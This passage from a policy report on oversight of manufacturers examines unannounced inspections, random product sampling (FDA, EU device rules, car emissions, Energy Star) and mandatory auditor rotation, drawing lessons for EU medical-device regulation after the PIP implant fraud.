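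Unpredictable timing would save about 89 more lives a year without more inspectors, the same number that a 10 per cent increase in inspections would save. This is because the first small increase in the chance of an inspection raises effort a good deal, and further increases raise it less. Concentrating the risk of inspection in several months therefore achieves less than spreading it over the year. However, some homes would go longer without a visit, which would leave the regulator with 2.7 per cent less information about quality in an average week.

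These are simulations, and no regulator has tried the schedule. The pattern of effort and survival comes directly from the data and is more certain than the 10 per cent figure.

The study gives the strongest evidence in this section against relying on for-cause audits alone. American inspectors also investigate complaints from residents and their families, so nursing homes face for-cause visits at any time of year. The homes still slackened between routine inspections. The Commission's reform would combine for-cause audits with announced surveillance audits. That combination resembles the fixed-interval simulation, in which nursing homes know exactly when inspectors will come.

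Switching back and forth with the audit calendar should be less attractive to a manufacturer than to a nursing home. A home can cut staff hours one week and restore them the next, but a manufacturer that changes a material may also have to change its purchasing, mixing and records. Some manufacturers will therefore avoid cheating. Others, like PIP, will cheat all the time and hide it when auditors are due, which is easier when the date is predictable.

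### Drug factories in India and China

The closest comparison for device manufacturers is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects the factories that supply American patients. For years its inspections in the United States were almost always unannounced, but it gave foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice, according to testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Staff at the FDA's offices in China and India gave five days' notice or less, but in 2018 they took part in only 27 per cent of the inspections in China and 10 per cent of those in India.

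The FDA began trying short-notice inspections more widely in India in 2013. Altaf Lal, the new head of its India office, proposed making every inspection there unannounced or nearly so. The journalist Katherine Eban described one of the first visits in an article excerpted by the pharmaceutical blog Chemjobber (2019). Two inspectors were due at a plant on a Monday in January 2014, but they feared that the company had heard about the visit, so they went on Sunday instead. The date of a surprise visit can leak through the arrangements for visas, hotels and drivers.

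The agency ended the programme in 2015. Senator Chuck Grassley later complained that it did so without explanation, even though the visits had "exposed widespread malfeasance", as RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported. He also said the FDA did not track whether it had announced a foreign inspection. If so, its records from those years cannot show how much difference notice made.

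A second pilot, which began in India in March 2022 and later extended to China, was designed to allow a proper comparison. The FDA planned about 250 inspections with at least eight weeks' notice and about 250 "unannounced" ones, meaning with 72 hours' notice or less. By May 2024, according to a GAO review published that November, it had started 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. Travel restrictions and new Chinese security laws had slowed the work. The FDA had also decided to send two investigators instead of the usual one on each unannounced visit, for their safety.

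An internal evaluation of the first phase in India, from April 2023, described some practical problems. At two plants, inspectors found another country's regulator already at work. One company had gone out of business, and another was not ready for an inspection. The FDA reassigned both teams to other plants the next day. The agency was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. It has not published how often each kind of visit found serious violations.

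The FDA nevertheless announced in May 2025 that it would expand unannounced inspections to foreign factories generally. It argued that even with advance warning, foreign plants had serious deficiencies more than twice as often as domestic ones. This comparison cannot show what surprise adds, because foreign plants may simply be worse, or the FDA may pick riskier ones to visit. If anything, it shows that inspectors can find a great deal at plants that have had weeks to prepare.

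The share of inspections that the FDA's India office made unannounced rose from 47 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year to 87 per cent in the first part of fiscal 2026, while the China office's share rose from 19 to 61 per cent, according to FDA figures in Lachman Consultants' *Inspectional Enterprise the FDA Is Building for Tomorrow* (2026). India's share rose mostly because announced inspections fell from about 74 to 10. The India office made about 65 unannounced inspections out of 139 in the full year and about 66 out of 76 in the part year. In China, the number of unannounced inspections rose from about 36 to 70.

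The FDA may struggle to complete the comparison group for its pilot because so few announced inspections are left. That would be unfortunate, since the pilot comes closest to testing the effect of surprise in factories that have problems to hide and business to lose. Any analysis will also have to account for differences between inspectors. In 2024 the leaders of a congressional committee complained of "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" in India and China.

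The FDA is making unannounced visits routine for foreign factories, while the European Commission wants to reserve them for factories under suspicion. Neither has published evidence to justify its choice. The American cases suggest that a European for-cause rule would be harder to apply abroad, because warnings from former workers, local doctors or journalists may take longer to reach a notified body on another continent.

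### Random or targeted visits

The best argument for a for-cause rule comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the environmental regulator there to double the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of polluting plants. The regulator's staff normally decided for themselves which plants to visit, but the extra visits had to be random. (The same researchers had published a separate experiment with Gujarat's private auditors in 2013.)

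Doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly, probably because the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on the worst polluters. Half the plants got fewer than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

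Penalties were part of the explanation. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues found that the costs of regulation fell largely on extremely polluting plants. A random visit to a moderate polluter was therefore unlikely to cost the plant much, even if the inspector found a violation. More visits, even unpredictable ones, do little to deter firms for which *F* is close to zero.

The result supports the Commission's claim that auditors should spend their time where they expect trouble, but it gives less support to dropping random visits. The regulator in Gujarat was a public body that could visit any plant as often as it liked, whereas a notified body would be choosing which of its own paying clients to surprise. The Gujarat inspectors could also visit on suspicion, without waiting for an incident or a formal warning. They must have learned a good deal about a plant from ten visits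 a year, but a notified body under the new rule might see a manufacturer once in two years, by appointment.

Even with these advantages, the regulator had poor information about pollution, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Random visits are one way to get such information, because they reach firms that nobody suspects. Targeting probably works better for pollution than for a well-concealed fraud, because a smokestack is harder to hide than the composition of a gel.

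In fiscal 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA postponed most routine inspections and made more for-cause inspections than routine surveillance ones. The share of inspections with its most serious classification rose to 30 per cent, from 13 per cent in 2019. But the number of inspections fell from 1,671 to 365 over the same period, so the number of serious cases fell by about half, from roughly 220 to 110, calculated from the totals and percentages that GAO reports.

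This is an imperfect test, since the FDA was inspecting few foreign plants that year and would have found fewer violations under any rule. But it suggests caution in judging the European reform. If notified bodies visit only manufacturers they already suspect, a larger share of their surprise audits will find violations. The Commission could easily present this as success even if more violations went unnoticed.

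The United States is now trying shorter inspections for nursing homes with good records. Since 8 September 2026, inspectors have carried out fewer tasks and looked at fewer residents in the homes that the federal government rates as lower risk, about 12 per cent of the total. The government says this will free inspectors for complaints and overdue inspections. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), which campaigns for residents, objects that inspectors miss so many violations that a good record proves little, and that a home can deteriorate quickly when its staffing, management or owners' financial priorities change.

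The policy is milder than the Commission's proposal because the chosen homes still get a routine visit, though in the model that visit is less likely to find a problem. It should also be easier to evaluate. As long as nursing homes keep reporting their daily staffing, researchers can check whether homes with lighter surveys cut staffing more between visits than similar homes that narrowly missed the lower-risk list. European regulators have no comparable daily record of what device manufacturers put into their products.

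## Random sample testing of products

A manufacturer can tidy its records and storeroom before inspectors arrive, but it can't change products already in shops or hospitals. Tests on units sampled there therefore rely less on what the manufacturer chooses to show. The strength of the evidence depends on how many units the tester examines, who picks them and what the laboratory measures.

### How many units are enough

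Suppose that a share *p* of a manufacturer's output has a defect. A unit drawn at random is free of it with probability 1 − *p*. If a tester draws *n* units independently, the probability that all of them are free of the defect is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one defective unit is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95 per cent chance of detection, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05. The table gives the smallest sample that achieves this and the chance of detection with a sample of five.

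| Share of output with the defect | Units needed for 95% confidence | Chance of detection with 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 5 | 97% |
| 10% | 29 | 41% |
| 1% | 299 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.5% |

If a defect is rare and affects a proportion *p* of units, a tester needs to sample roughly 3 divided by *p* units to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one defective unit. If 30 units all pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the defect affects fewer than about one unit in ten, but it could still affect one in twenty.

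A very large factory needs no bigger sample than a fairly large one, because the sample size depends on the share of defective units, not their number. Small manufacturers are harder to check. If a company makes 300 implants a year and three are defective, a tester must sample 189 implants to be 95 per cent confident of finding at least one of the three, and many tests destroy the product. Sample testing is therefore best at finding faults that affect much of the output, such as a substituted material or a design that never performed as claimed, and poor at finding rare faults such as an occasional unsterile package.

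### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes a random draw. Units from one production batch tend to resemble each other, so 29 units from a single batch may reveal little more than one unit would. PIP's gel varied from batch to batch, so a tester assessing a year's output would have had to sample throughout the year.

It also assumes that the seller doesn't choose the units. A seller who knows which units are defective can send only good ones, and a larger sample then makes the false result more convincing.

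Finally, a test that does not measure the defective property will not find the defect, however large the sample. If the test catches the defect in only a share *t* of defective units, *p* in the formula becomes *tp*. If 10 per cent of units are defective and the test misses half of them, the sample needed rises from 29 units to 59.

Chemical analysis of one or two implants picked by an auditor would very probably have exposed PIP's fraud. The company bought none of the approved gel in 2004, so unless it had a lot of old stock, nearly every implant it filled that year contained its own mixture. Tests of shell strength could have missed the fraud even in a sample of a thousand implants.

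The formula also helps explain the five clean implants that PIP sent to the French regulator in 2001. If three quarters of the company's implants had already contained the substitute, five drawn at random would all have been clean only about once in a thousand times. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, so either PIP switched to the substitute later or it deliberately chose clean implants to send.

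### Testing devices under the MDR

In European device regulation, "sampling" can mean either that a notified body tests a sample of devices or that it reviews a sample of the manufacturer's technical documentation. Only product testing can show that a device differs from that documentation.

During an unannounced audit, the MDR requires the notified body to test an adequate sample of finished devices or devices in production. The notified body may also test devices from the market, or test those instead. If a sample differs from the approved specification, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate. For devices in the highest risk class, its surveillance must also include a test of the approved parts or materials that are essential to the device's integrity, a rule that closely fits the case of PIP's gel.

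The regulation does not define an adequate sample. In a 2013 recommendation, the European Commission advised notified bodies that had assessed a product's design to sample at least three types of device, or one type in every hundred if the manufacturer made more than 99. Different sizes of the same device did not count as separate types unless the size itself created a risk. The tests could also take place in an outside laboratory.

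These minimums set how many types auditors must test, not how many units of each. Testing one unit from each of three types will reveal a substituted material if every unit of one of those types contains it. But if a manufacturer makes 90 types and cheats on only one, there is a 97 per cent chance that the auditors will pick three others. Even if they pick the right type, testing one unit has only a one in ten chance of finding a fault that affects a tenth of that type's output.

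Devices from the market have some advantages over devices from the factory, because they can come from many months of production and the manufacturer need not know that anyone is testing them. However, a notified body can't buy some devices, such as implants, in shops. The 2013 text therefore suggested that national authorities could help to obtain samples, and that auditors could test equipment already installed at a customer's site.

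The Commission's proposal to allow unannounced audits only for cause would probably make product tests rarer as well, since the MDR makes testing part of these audits. Notified bodies could make up for this by testing more devices taken from the market, which they can do without visiting the manufacturer.

### Batch tests for the riskiest diagnostics

The EU's separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics goes further for class D, its highest risk class, which includes the tests that screen donated blood for HIV and hepatitis. A faulty batch of these tests could expose many patients to infected blood before anyone noticed.

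The manufacturer must test every batch and send the reports to its notified body. The manufacturer or the notified body also sends samples to an EU reference laboratory, if the Commission has designated one for that kind of test. The laboratory reports its findings to the notified body, which has at most 30 days from receipt of the samples to object. If the notified body doesn't object, the manufacturer may sell the batch.

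This arrangement deals well with variation between batches because every batch is tested. Kits in one batch share the same ingredients, so a few of them can represent the rest fairly well. The arrangement gives less protection against fraud, because the manufacturer may send the samples itself, under conditions agreed beforehand. This weakness is probably acceptable if the main danger is an honest production error, but a dishonest company could prepare good kits for the laboratory.

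### Cars after the Volkswagen fraud

European authorities approve a type of car by testing a representative vehicle, and the manufacturer then sells copies of it. For many years the emissions test took place only in a laboratory, on a fixed driving cycle. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. In ordinary driving the same software let emissions rise far above the legal limits, as the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* explains. Even a large random sample of these cars could have passed the laboratory test.

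Testing a few cars on the road was enough to reveal the excess emissions. According to *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, European tests had shown since 2012 that diesels emitted too much nitrogen oxide (NOx) in real driving. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) tested three diesel cars on American roads. Two were Volkswagens, and both emitted many times the legal limit. The researchers published their results in 2014, and the fraud became public the following year.

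Since September 2017, the EU has required new models to pass a road test as well as a better laboratory test before approval. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), in force for new vehicles since September 2020, also requires every member state to test vehicles already on the market. Each year, a country must carry out at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, and at least five in total. In countries that carry out more than five, emissions tests must make up at least 20 per cent of the required number. A country with two million new registrations must therefore run at least 50 tests, including at least ten on emissions.

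Authorities can demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms, which is useful when the violation is in the code. The regulation calls for "statistically relevant samples", but it also directs authorities to consider risk and substantiated complaints. Because this makes the selection partly targeted, the failure rates don't show how common violations are in the whole market.

The Commission runs further tests at its own expense. *Compliance verification by the Commission*, the European Union article that governs these tests, allows it to select new vehicles, which the manufacturer must supply for fair compensation, or to test registered cars if their owners agree. If the Commission hires a testing company, it may not use the one that tested the type for approval. It must publish its findings and name the manufacturer. According to the news site EUbusiness, the Commission has no minimum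 number of tests and chooses cases based on risk and suspicion, and both the Commission and any national authority can now order a recall. Previously, the country that had approved the type had to coordinate every recall.

The Joint Research Centre does this testing for the Commission. Its 2023 brief covers 117 cars tested on the road since 2015. Most of the diesels approved before the road test existed emitted far more NOx than their laboratory limits of 180 or 80 milligrams per kilometre, and some emitted several grams. The roughly 90 cars approved under the road test all met their road limits, which were looser than the laboratory ones. The first diesels under the new rules could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams, and later ones 1.43 times, but even 168 milligrams was a small fraction of what the worst older cars emitted.

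The researchers chose which models to test according to their technology, their sales and the main groups of manufacturers. If the 90 cars had instead been a random sample of models, the formula would put the share of failing models below about 3.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The test results are good evidence about popular cars but weaker evidence about models that sell in small numbers.

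Failures clearly fell, but sample testing probably deserves only a little of the credit. The drop was between cars approved under the old rules and those approved under the new ones, which needed better exhaust treatment to be approved at all. Sampling confirmed that cars in use kept to the standard, but it did not clean up the older ones. The ICCT's *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023) warned that older diesels, including early models under the current Euro 6 standard, still had high NOx emissions on the road.

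Another limit of sample tests is that they can show that a product differs from what the certifier approved, but can't correct an approval that was too lenient. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024), which gives the Commission's results for 2023, reports no failures in the standard laboratory and road tests, and one car that failed a durability test. Some petrol cars nevertheless emitted high levels of carbon monoxide in particular conditions, and one diesel emitted a lot of NOx at high altitude. In every case the cause was an engine control strategy that the national authority had checked and, in principle, approved.

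Germany's motor transport authority (KBA) has found a much higher failure rate, though for a wider range of products. Its *Marktüberwachungsbericht 2023* (2024) lists 552 checks on vehicles, parts and equipment such as child seats and wheels, and 191 objections, or 35 per cent. But 140 of the objections followed defect reports from manufacturers. The other checks produced 51 objections, a rate of 12 per cent if the 552 include the reported cases and 9 per cent if they do not. In exhaust emissions tests, the KBA varies the temperature and driving cycle, partly so that manufacturers cannot predict the test, which is the most direct defence against software like Volkswagen's.

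Sweden has published results from a different programme, in which the authority that approved a type of car also tests cars of that type in use. *In-Service Conformity Report 2024* (Lindell, 2025) records that the Swedish Transport Agency tested 55 vehicles and found one that exceeded a limit. The agency then tested a fourth car from the same family and passed the whole family. This is a reasonable response to a single bad result, since one car may be faulty when the design is sound, but the agency was also judging its own earlier approval.

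Nobody can yet tell from national data whether failures have fallen across the EU since 2020. The EU's 2018 regulation gave member states until 1 September 2025 to report on how the system was working, and gave the Commission another year to evaluate it (European Union, 2018). Peter Teffer, a journalist at the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money, asked the Commission for the national reports in May 2026. After receiving the reply, he reported that only three countries had sent one (Teffer, 2026).

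### Energy Star

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) manages Energy Star, a voluntary label for products that use less energy than similar ones. In 2010, manufacturers still largely certified their own products. *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how Congress's auditors tested the system by inventing four companies and applying for the label for 20 fictitious products. They obtained it for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock.

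Since 2011, an independent body has had to certify each ENERGY STAR product based on tests in an EPA-recognised laboratory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*. The certification bodies must also retest some models every year. In a 2010 pilot, the US Department of Energy chose and bought the products itself and picked the laboratory (DOE, 2012). The permanent system gave these tasks mostly to the certification bodies, although the department planned to keep testing some products itself.

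ENERGY STAR (2026) requires tests on at least 10 per cent of the models in many product categories each year. The EPA may nominate up to half of the models each certification body tests, and the body must choose the rest at random. The body then obtains the products and sends them to a recognised third-party laboratory. If a chosen model is unavailable, the body replaces it with another from the same brand where possible. This is practical, but a brand's weakest model might escape testing if it is hard to buy that month.

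The number of units obtained for testing depends on how the model first qualified. EPA's *Directive #2011-04, ENERGY STAR Verification Testing for Certification Bodies* (2024) calls for one test if the original approval relied on one. If the approval relied on several units, the certification body obtains four at once and has one tested. The laboratory tests the other three only if the first misses the requirement by 5 per cent or more, and the certification body then applies a statistical rule to the results. Obtaining all four at the start prevents the manufacturer from improving the later units after learning that the first failed.

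Like a notified body, a certifier may lose a client's goodwill if it finds a failure. But a laboratory takes the measurements, the certifier must report failures to the EPA, and the EPA decides whether to disqualify the model, so the certifier has less room to play down a bad result than TÜV Rheinland's auditors had when they judged how serious PIP's problems were. The brand can dispute the failure before it loses the label.

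EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that certification bodies tested 1,218 models in 2023 and the EPA disqualified 74. The agency gives the compliance rate as 94 per cent. That figure is approximate, because some of the 74 may have failed their tests in an earlier year. It also combines randomly chosen models with those the EPA nominated, so it can't serve as an estimate for all labelled products. Separate figures for the two groups would show how common failures are and whether the EPA is good at predicting where they will occur.

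Lighting accounted for most of the disqualifications. For lamps, light fittings and decorative lights, the certification bodies tested 132 models and the EPA disqualified 45. For all other products, they tested 1,086 and the EPA disqualified 29, or under 3 per cent. A rate for lighting would be misleading because many of the failures seem to date from earlier tests. The EPA disqualified 18 LED lamps in a year when the certification bodies tested only 21.

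The best evidence that testing reduced failures also comes from light bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs failed so often that from 2013 the EPA required extra tests on other models from the factories that had made the failing bulbs, including models sold under other brands. Brands also had to document that the factory had improved its quality control. The disqualification rate for these bulbs then "decreased meaningfully", according to ENERGY STAR. The drop is encouraging because the extra tests targeted factories with poor records, where one would expect more failures. But the weakest suppliers may have left the programme, and there was no comparison group. Lighting was still the worst category ten years later, by which time LEDs had largely replaced the older bulbs.

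For most other products the deterrent is probably modest. If the chance of a test is 10 per cent a year, a model sold for three years has a 27 per cent chance of being tested. But a brand with 20 models can expect about two tests a year, and the EPA publishes the names of disqualified products. Large brands therefore have more reason to be careful than a company that sells one model and then leaves the market.

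### Sampling documents, and what it costs

When a notified body samples technical documentation, it reads the manufacturer's files to check whether the design and its supporting evidence meet the legal requirements. This can reveal problems that no test of a finished device would show, such as weak clinical evidence. But it would have found nothing wrong at PIP, because the company's file described the approved gel.

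The practice mainly concerns medium-risk devices, because a single certificate can cover many of them. Before issuing the certificate, the notified body must assess the file of at least one representative device from each group of similar products. It then reads more files during its yearly surveillance, until it has covered the whole range. Under the 2013 recommendation, if a file raised doubts about a device, the notified body was to have the device tested. If the device failed, the notified body was to find out whether a flaw in the quality management system had caused the failure.

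The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would end the yearly sampling. After the first certification, notified bodies would review files only for a reason, such as incidents, problems in the quality system or a significant change. They could still ask for a file at any time if they needed to verify compliance. The Commission argues that the present rule can mean rereading unchanged documents, which is a fair criticism for older devices. The proposal's passage on sampling gives no figure for how often the reviews have found a fault.

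To estimate the cost, the Commission assumed a fee of €36,000 per file and a typical number of files for each size of manufacturer. For medical devices other than diagnostics, its median assumptions imply the following fees.

| Company size | Groups of devices | Files read per group each year | Yearly fees per manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 5 | 3 | €540,000 |
| Large | 3 | 2 | €216,000 |
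| Medium | 3 | 2 | €216,000 |
| Micro and small | 1 | 1 | €36,000 |

With diagnostics included, this comes to €1.76 billion in each year of surveillance, for about 49,000 files. The Commission counts only four of every five years because it treats the fifth as part of renewing the certificate, so its estimate is €1.4 billion a year, with a range of €0.75 billion to €2.07 billion under its low and high assumptions. If a fifth of the reviews continued for cause, the reform would save €1.1 billion a year.

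Notified bodies do not seem to earn nearly that much. All 50 had a combined revenue of €475 million in 2024, according to Team-NB's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), with €219 million from quality system certificates and €256 million from product certificates. Team-NB was objecting to the Commission's broader claim that changes to conformity assessment would save €2.1 billion. But the revenue figures cast just as much doubt on the estimate for documents, because the Commission counted only the fees that notified bodies charge. By that estimate, the fees for reading sampled files would be three times the notified bodies' total revenue.

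Timing may explain part of the gap. Manufacturers have until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to move to the new rules, after which notified bodies will have more certificates to supervise. Even then, the estimate implies that each notified body would read nearly 800 sampled files a year on average, on top of its audits and new applications. The Commission has probably overestimated the fee, the number of files or both. Even if notified bodies had earned all their 2024 revenue from document sampling, cutting that sampling by four fifths would have saved €380 million, about a third of the official figure.

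Manufacturers would also save some staff time, which the Commission left out of its estimate. Team-NB represents the companies that would lose the fees, so its figures deserve the same scrutiny as the Commission's. Its warning that oversight would fall below the level of the old directives has some support in the 2013 recommendation, which called for notified bodies to sample every category of device within five years. Under the proposal, a manufacturer's file could go unread for much longer than that if the company reported no significant changes and nobody traced an injury to the device.

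## Mandatory rotation of auditors

Surprise visits and sample tests can help an auditor find more problems, but they do little to stop an auditor from finding a problem and then playing it down, as TÜV Rheinland's auditors did at PIP. Rotation rules are meant to prevent this by limiting how long an auditor and a client can work together. Almost all the evidence on these rules comes from audits of company accounts.

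### The ten-year limit in the EU

The EU adopted Regulation 537/2014 after the 2008 financial crisis, and its rotation rules have applied since June 2016. They cover listed companies, banks, insurers and any other organisations a member state adds. Article 17, which Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces in full, allows such a company to keep the same audit firm for no more than ten years. Neither the firm nor any member of its network in the EU may then audit the company for four years.

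Member states can shorten or extend the ten-year limit. They may raise the limit to 20 years if the company holds a public tender at the end of the first period, and to 24 years if it then hires two or more firms to audit its accounts jointly. In exceptional cases the national authority may grant up to two further years.

A tender makes the existing auditor compete for the work, but the company can reappoint it. In countries that allow an extension after a tender, an audit firm can stay for 20 years, which is longer than Arthur Andersen audited Enron. The European Commission originally proposed a limit of six years, according to Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio's *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (2020).

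The regulation also requires the partners who lead an audit to leave it after seven years and stay off it for three. The firm must gradually rotate the other senior members of the team.

An audit firm might try to restart the count of its years with a client by merging with another firm or by giving up the client for a year. After a merger, the regulation counts the years that either firm had already served. CEAOB's *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019), non-binding guidelines from the committee of EU audit supervisors, recommends also counting the earlier years if an auditor returns within four years.

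Countries have used their options very differently. Accountancy Europe's *Mandatory rotation of auditors* (2022), a survey by the accountancy profession's European federation, covers 30 countries as of November 2021. Twenty-five had a basic limit of ten years. Eighteen allowed a longer period after a tender and ten allowed one with joint audits, and the combinations produced 13 different sets of rules. The federation wants every country to offer both extensions, each for ten more years. That would make things simpler for multinational companies, but it would let audit firms keep their clients for longer.

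### Countries that rejected firm rotation or gave it up

*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) describes how the United States twice considered and rejected firm rotation. American accountants introduced a seven-year limit for partners in 1978, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cut to five. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office concluded that firm rotation might not be the most efficient reform, given its costs and the loss of the previous auditor's knowledge, and advised Congress to wait.

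In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, reconsidered whether to require companies to change audit firms periodically. It received 684 letters, most of them opposed to the idea. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the board from requiring firm rotation. The bill never became law, but the board dropped the idea in early 2014.

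Several other countries have tried firm rotation and abandoned it. Canada required it of financial institutions until 1991, and South Korea had a rule from 2006 to 2010. Spain introduced one in 1989 and repealed it in 1995, before any company had to change its auditor. Austria, the Czech Republic and Greece also briefly had rules. These four European countries had to bring firm rotation back when the EU made it compulsory. Italy is the main exception and has required firm rotation since 1975.

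### The value of future fees

Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, explained in 1981 why an auditor may give in to a client. A new auditor has to spend time learning how a company works, and the company has to help. The current auditor already has this knowledge, so it can charge somewhat more than the work costs without losing the client to a rival. Managers can put pressure on the auditor by threatening to replace it, because it would then lose this surplus.

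Suppose that the surplus is *m* a year, that *T* years of it remain, and that the auditor discounts future money at a rate *r*. The value of the surplus today is:

m × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

With no end date, this becomes *m* / *r*. The table uses a surplus of €1 million a year and a discount rate of 10 per cent.

| Years of fees remaining | Value today |
|---|---|
| No end date | €10.0 million |
| 24 | €9.0 million |
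| 20 | €8.5 million |
| 10 | €6.1 million |
| 3 | €2.5 million |
| 1 | €0.9 million |

Suppose the managers ask the auditor to accept an inflated profit and will dismiss it if it refuses. Refusing costs the auditor €10 million if its appointment has no end date, but only €2.5 million if the appointment has three years left. If the auditor accepts and the truth comes out, it may face lawsuits and fines and lose other clients. If it puts the expected cost of accepting at €5 million, it will accept when the appointment has no end date and refuse when three years are left.

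In this example, the auditor would still give in during its first three years under a ten-year limit, and during its first 13 under a 20-year limit. The EU's tender complicates the comparison, because the auditor may lose the contract after ten years. That risk makes its future fees worth less, but also gives it a reason to please the client shortly before the tender.

A client can still threaten to dismiss its auditor when there is a maximum term. Under the EU rule, a first appointment can be as short as one year, so the client can decline to renew it long before the limit. A single fixed term without renewal protects the auditor better, because the auditor cannot extend it by pleasing the client. Italy adopted this system in 2006, replacing three renewable terms of three years with one nine-year term. If a regulator chose the auditor, the client would have even less power to threaten the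 auditor.

Changing only the partner does not affect the firm's future fees from the client. It can still help if the problem is with the partner, for example if they have become friendly with the managers or are reluctant to admit an earlier mistake.

An auditor may take extra care before a successor arrives, which researchers call the embarrassment effect. The effect should be stronger when the successor comes from a rival firm, because a successor from the same firm has some interest in protecting its reputation.

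The main objections are that rotation may weaken audits at the beginning and end of each appointment, and that this could outweigh the gains in independence. A new auditor knows less about the company and may miss errors that the old one would have caught. An auditor about to leave has little reason to learn more about the company and may give its attention to clients it can keep.

### How researchers measure the quality of an audit

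Nobody can directly observe whether an auditor did a good job. Most companies receive a clean audit report, and false accounts may go undetected for years. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs, most often in the accounts.

Profit differs from cash because companies record some sales before customers pay and some costs before they pay suppliers. Accountants call these adjustments accruals. Accruals involve judgement, so managers often use them to change the reported profit. A strict auditor should accept fewer unusual accruals.

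One of the measures that Horton and colleagues use starts from working capital, which here means short-term assets such as stock and unpaid customer bills, minus short-term debts such as unpaid supplier bills. It leaves out cash, short-term investments and short-term loans. The researchers assume that working capital normally grows in line with sales, so the abnormal part is:

|this year's working capital − last year's working capital × (this year's sales / last year's sales)|

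Suppose a company has total assets of €200 million and working capital of €20 million. If its sales rise by 10 per cent, its working capital should rise to €22 million. If the company reports €30 million instead, the extra €8 million is abnormal. That is 4 per cent of its assets, which is about the median for the Italian companies in the study.

But the €8 million may have an innocent explanation, such as a large delivery to a customer just before the end of the year. The measure also uses the absolute value of the difference, so it treats overcautious accounts the same as inflated ones. Other measures have similar weaknesses.

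| Measure | Usual interpretation | Why it is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | The auditor let managers adjust the profit | The business may really have changed |
| Corrections of past accounts | An earlier audit missed an error | A better new auditor also produces more corrections |
| Warnings that a company may fail | The auditor was willing to deliver bad news | The company may simply be in worse condition |
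| Share price response to profits | Investors trust the accounts | Investors can be wrong about the auditor |
| Faults found by audit inspectors | The auditor did not do enough work | Inspectors examine only some audits |

Corrections are especially hard to interpret. If a company corrects its accounts more often after changing auditors, the new auditor may be finding its predecessor's mistakes, which is what rotation should achieve. But if the new auditor itself approved the accounts being corrected, the corrections count against rotation.

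### A new partner or a new firm

Italy has required rotation of both audit firms and audit partners since 2006, when it added a six-year limit for partners to its nine-year limit for firms. Horton and colleagues examined 1,100 sets of annual accounts from 227 non-financial companies on the Milan stock exchange between 2006 and 2012. The rules forced a change of firm in 76 cases and a change of partner within the same firm in 74.

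A new partner was associated with lower abnormal accruals. The measure based on working capital fell by 36 per cent of its average, and two other measures based on the accounts fell by 26 per cent. Changing the firm as well brought no additional improvement, and the working capital measure was significantly worse than after a change of partner alone. From 1993 to 2004, when Italy required rotation only of firms, a change of firm showed no relationship with any of the three measures.

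They offer two explanations. A new firm's ignorance of the client may cancel out the benefit of having a new person in charge, in which case partner rotation would be enough. Alternatively, partners may work carefully because they know that a rival firm will soon see the results, in which case partner rotation would achieve less on its own. Italy never had partner rotation without firm rotation, so its data cannot show which explanation is right. The rule also applied retrospectively in 2006, when 40 of the 150 changes took place, so part of the improvement may come from ending some unusually long relationships.

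Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 clients of the six largest American audit firms between 2008 and 2014. These clients changed audit partner 3,852 times, and 62 per cent of the changes were due to the five-year limit on partner tenure.

The researchers compared many measures of audit quality, including accruals, corrections and audit inspectors' findings. They found no decline in quality over a partner's five years and little sign that a new partner improved it. Weak tests are unlikely to explain this, since the researchers could have detected a change in abnormal accruals of less than 0.1 per cent of a company's assets per year. The one exception was that companies announced more corrections of their accounts in the two years after a new partner arrived.

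Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for quality to decline, especially in a country with strict supervision and a high risk of lawsuits. Their result also fits the theory that partner rotation works in Italy because firms must rotate too. But Italy and the United States differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The American study is the better guide to a rule that rotates partners but not firms, because it is much larger and tests that rule directly.

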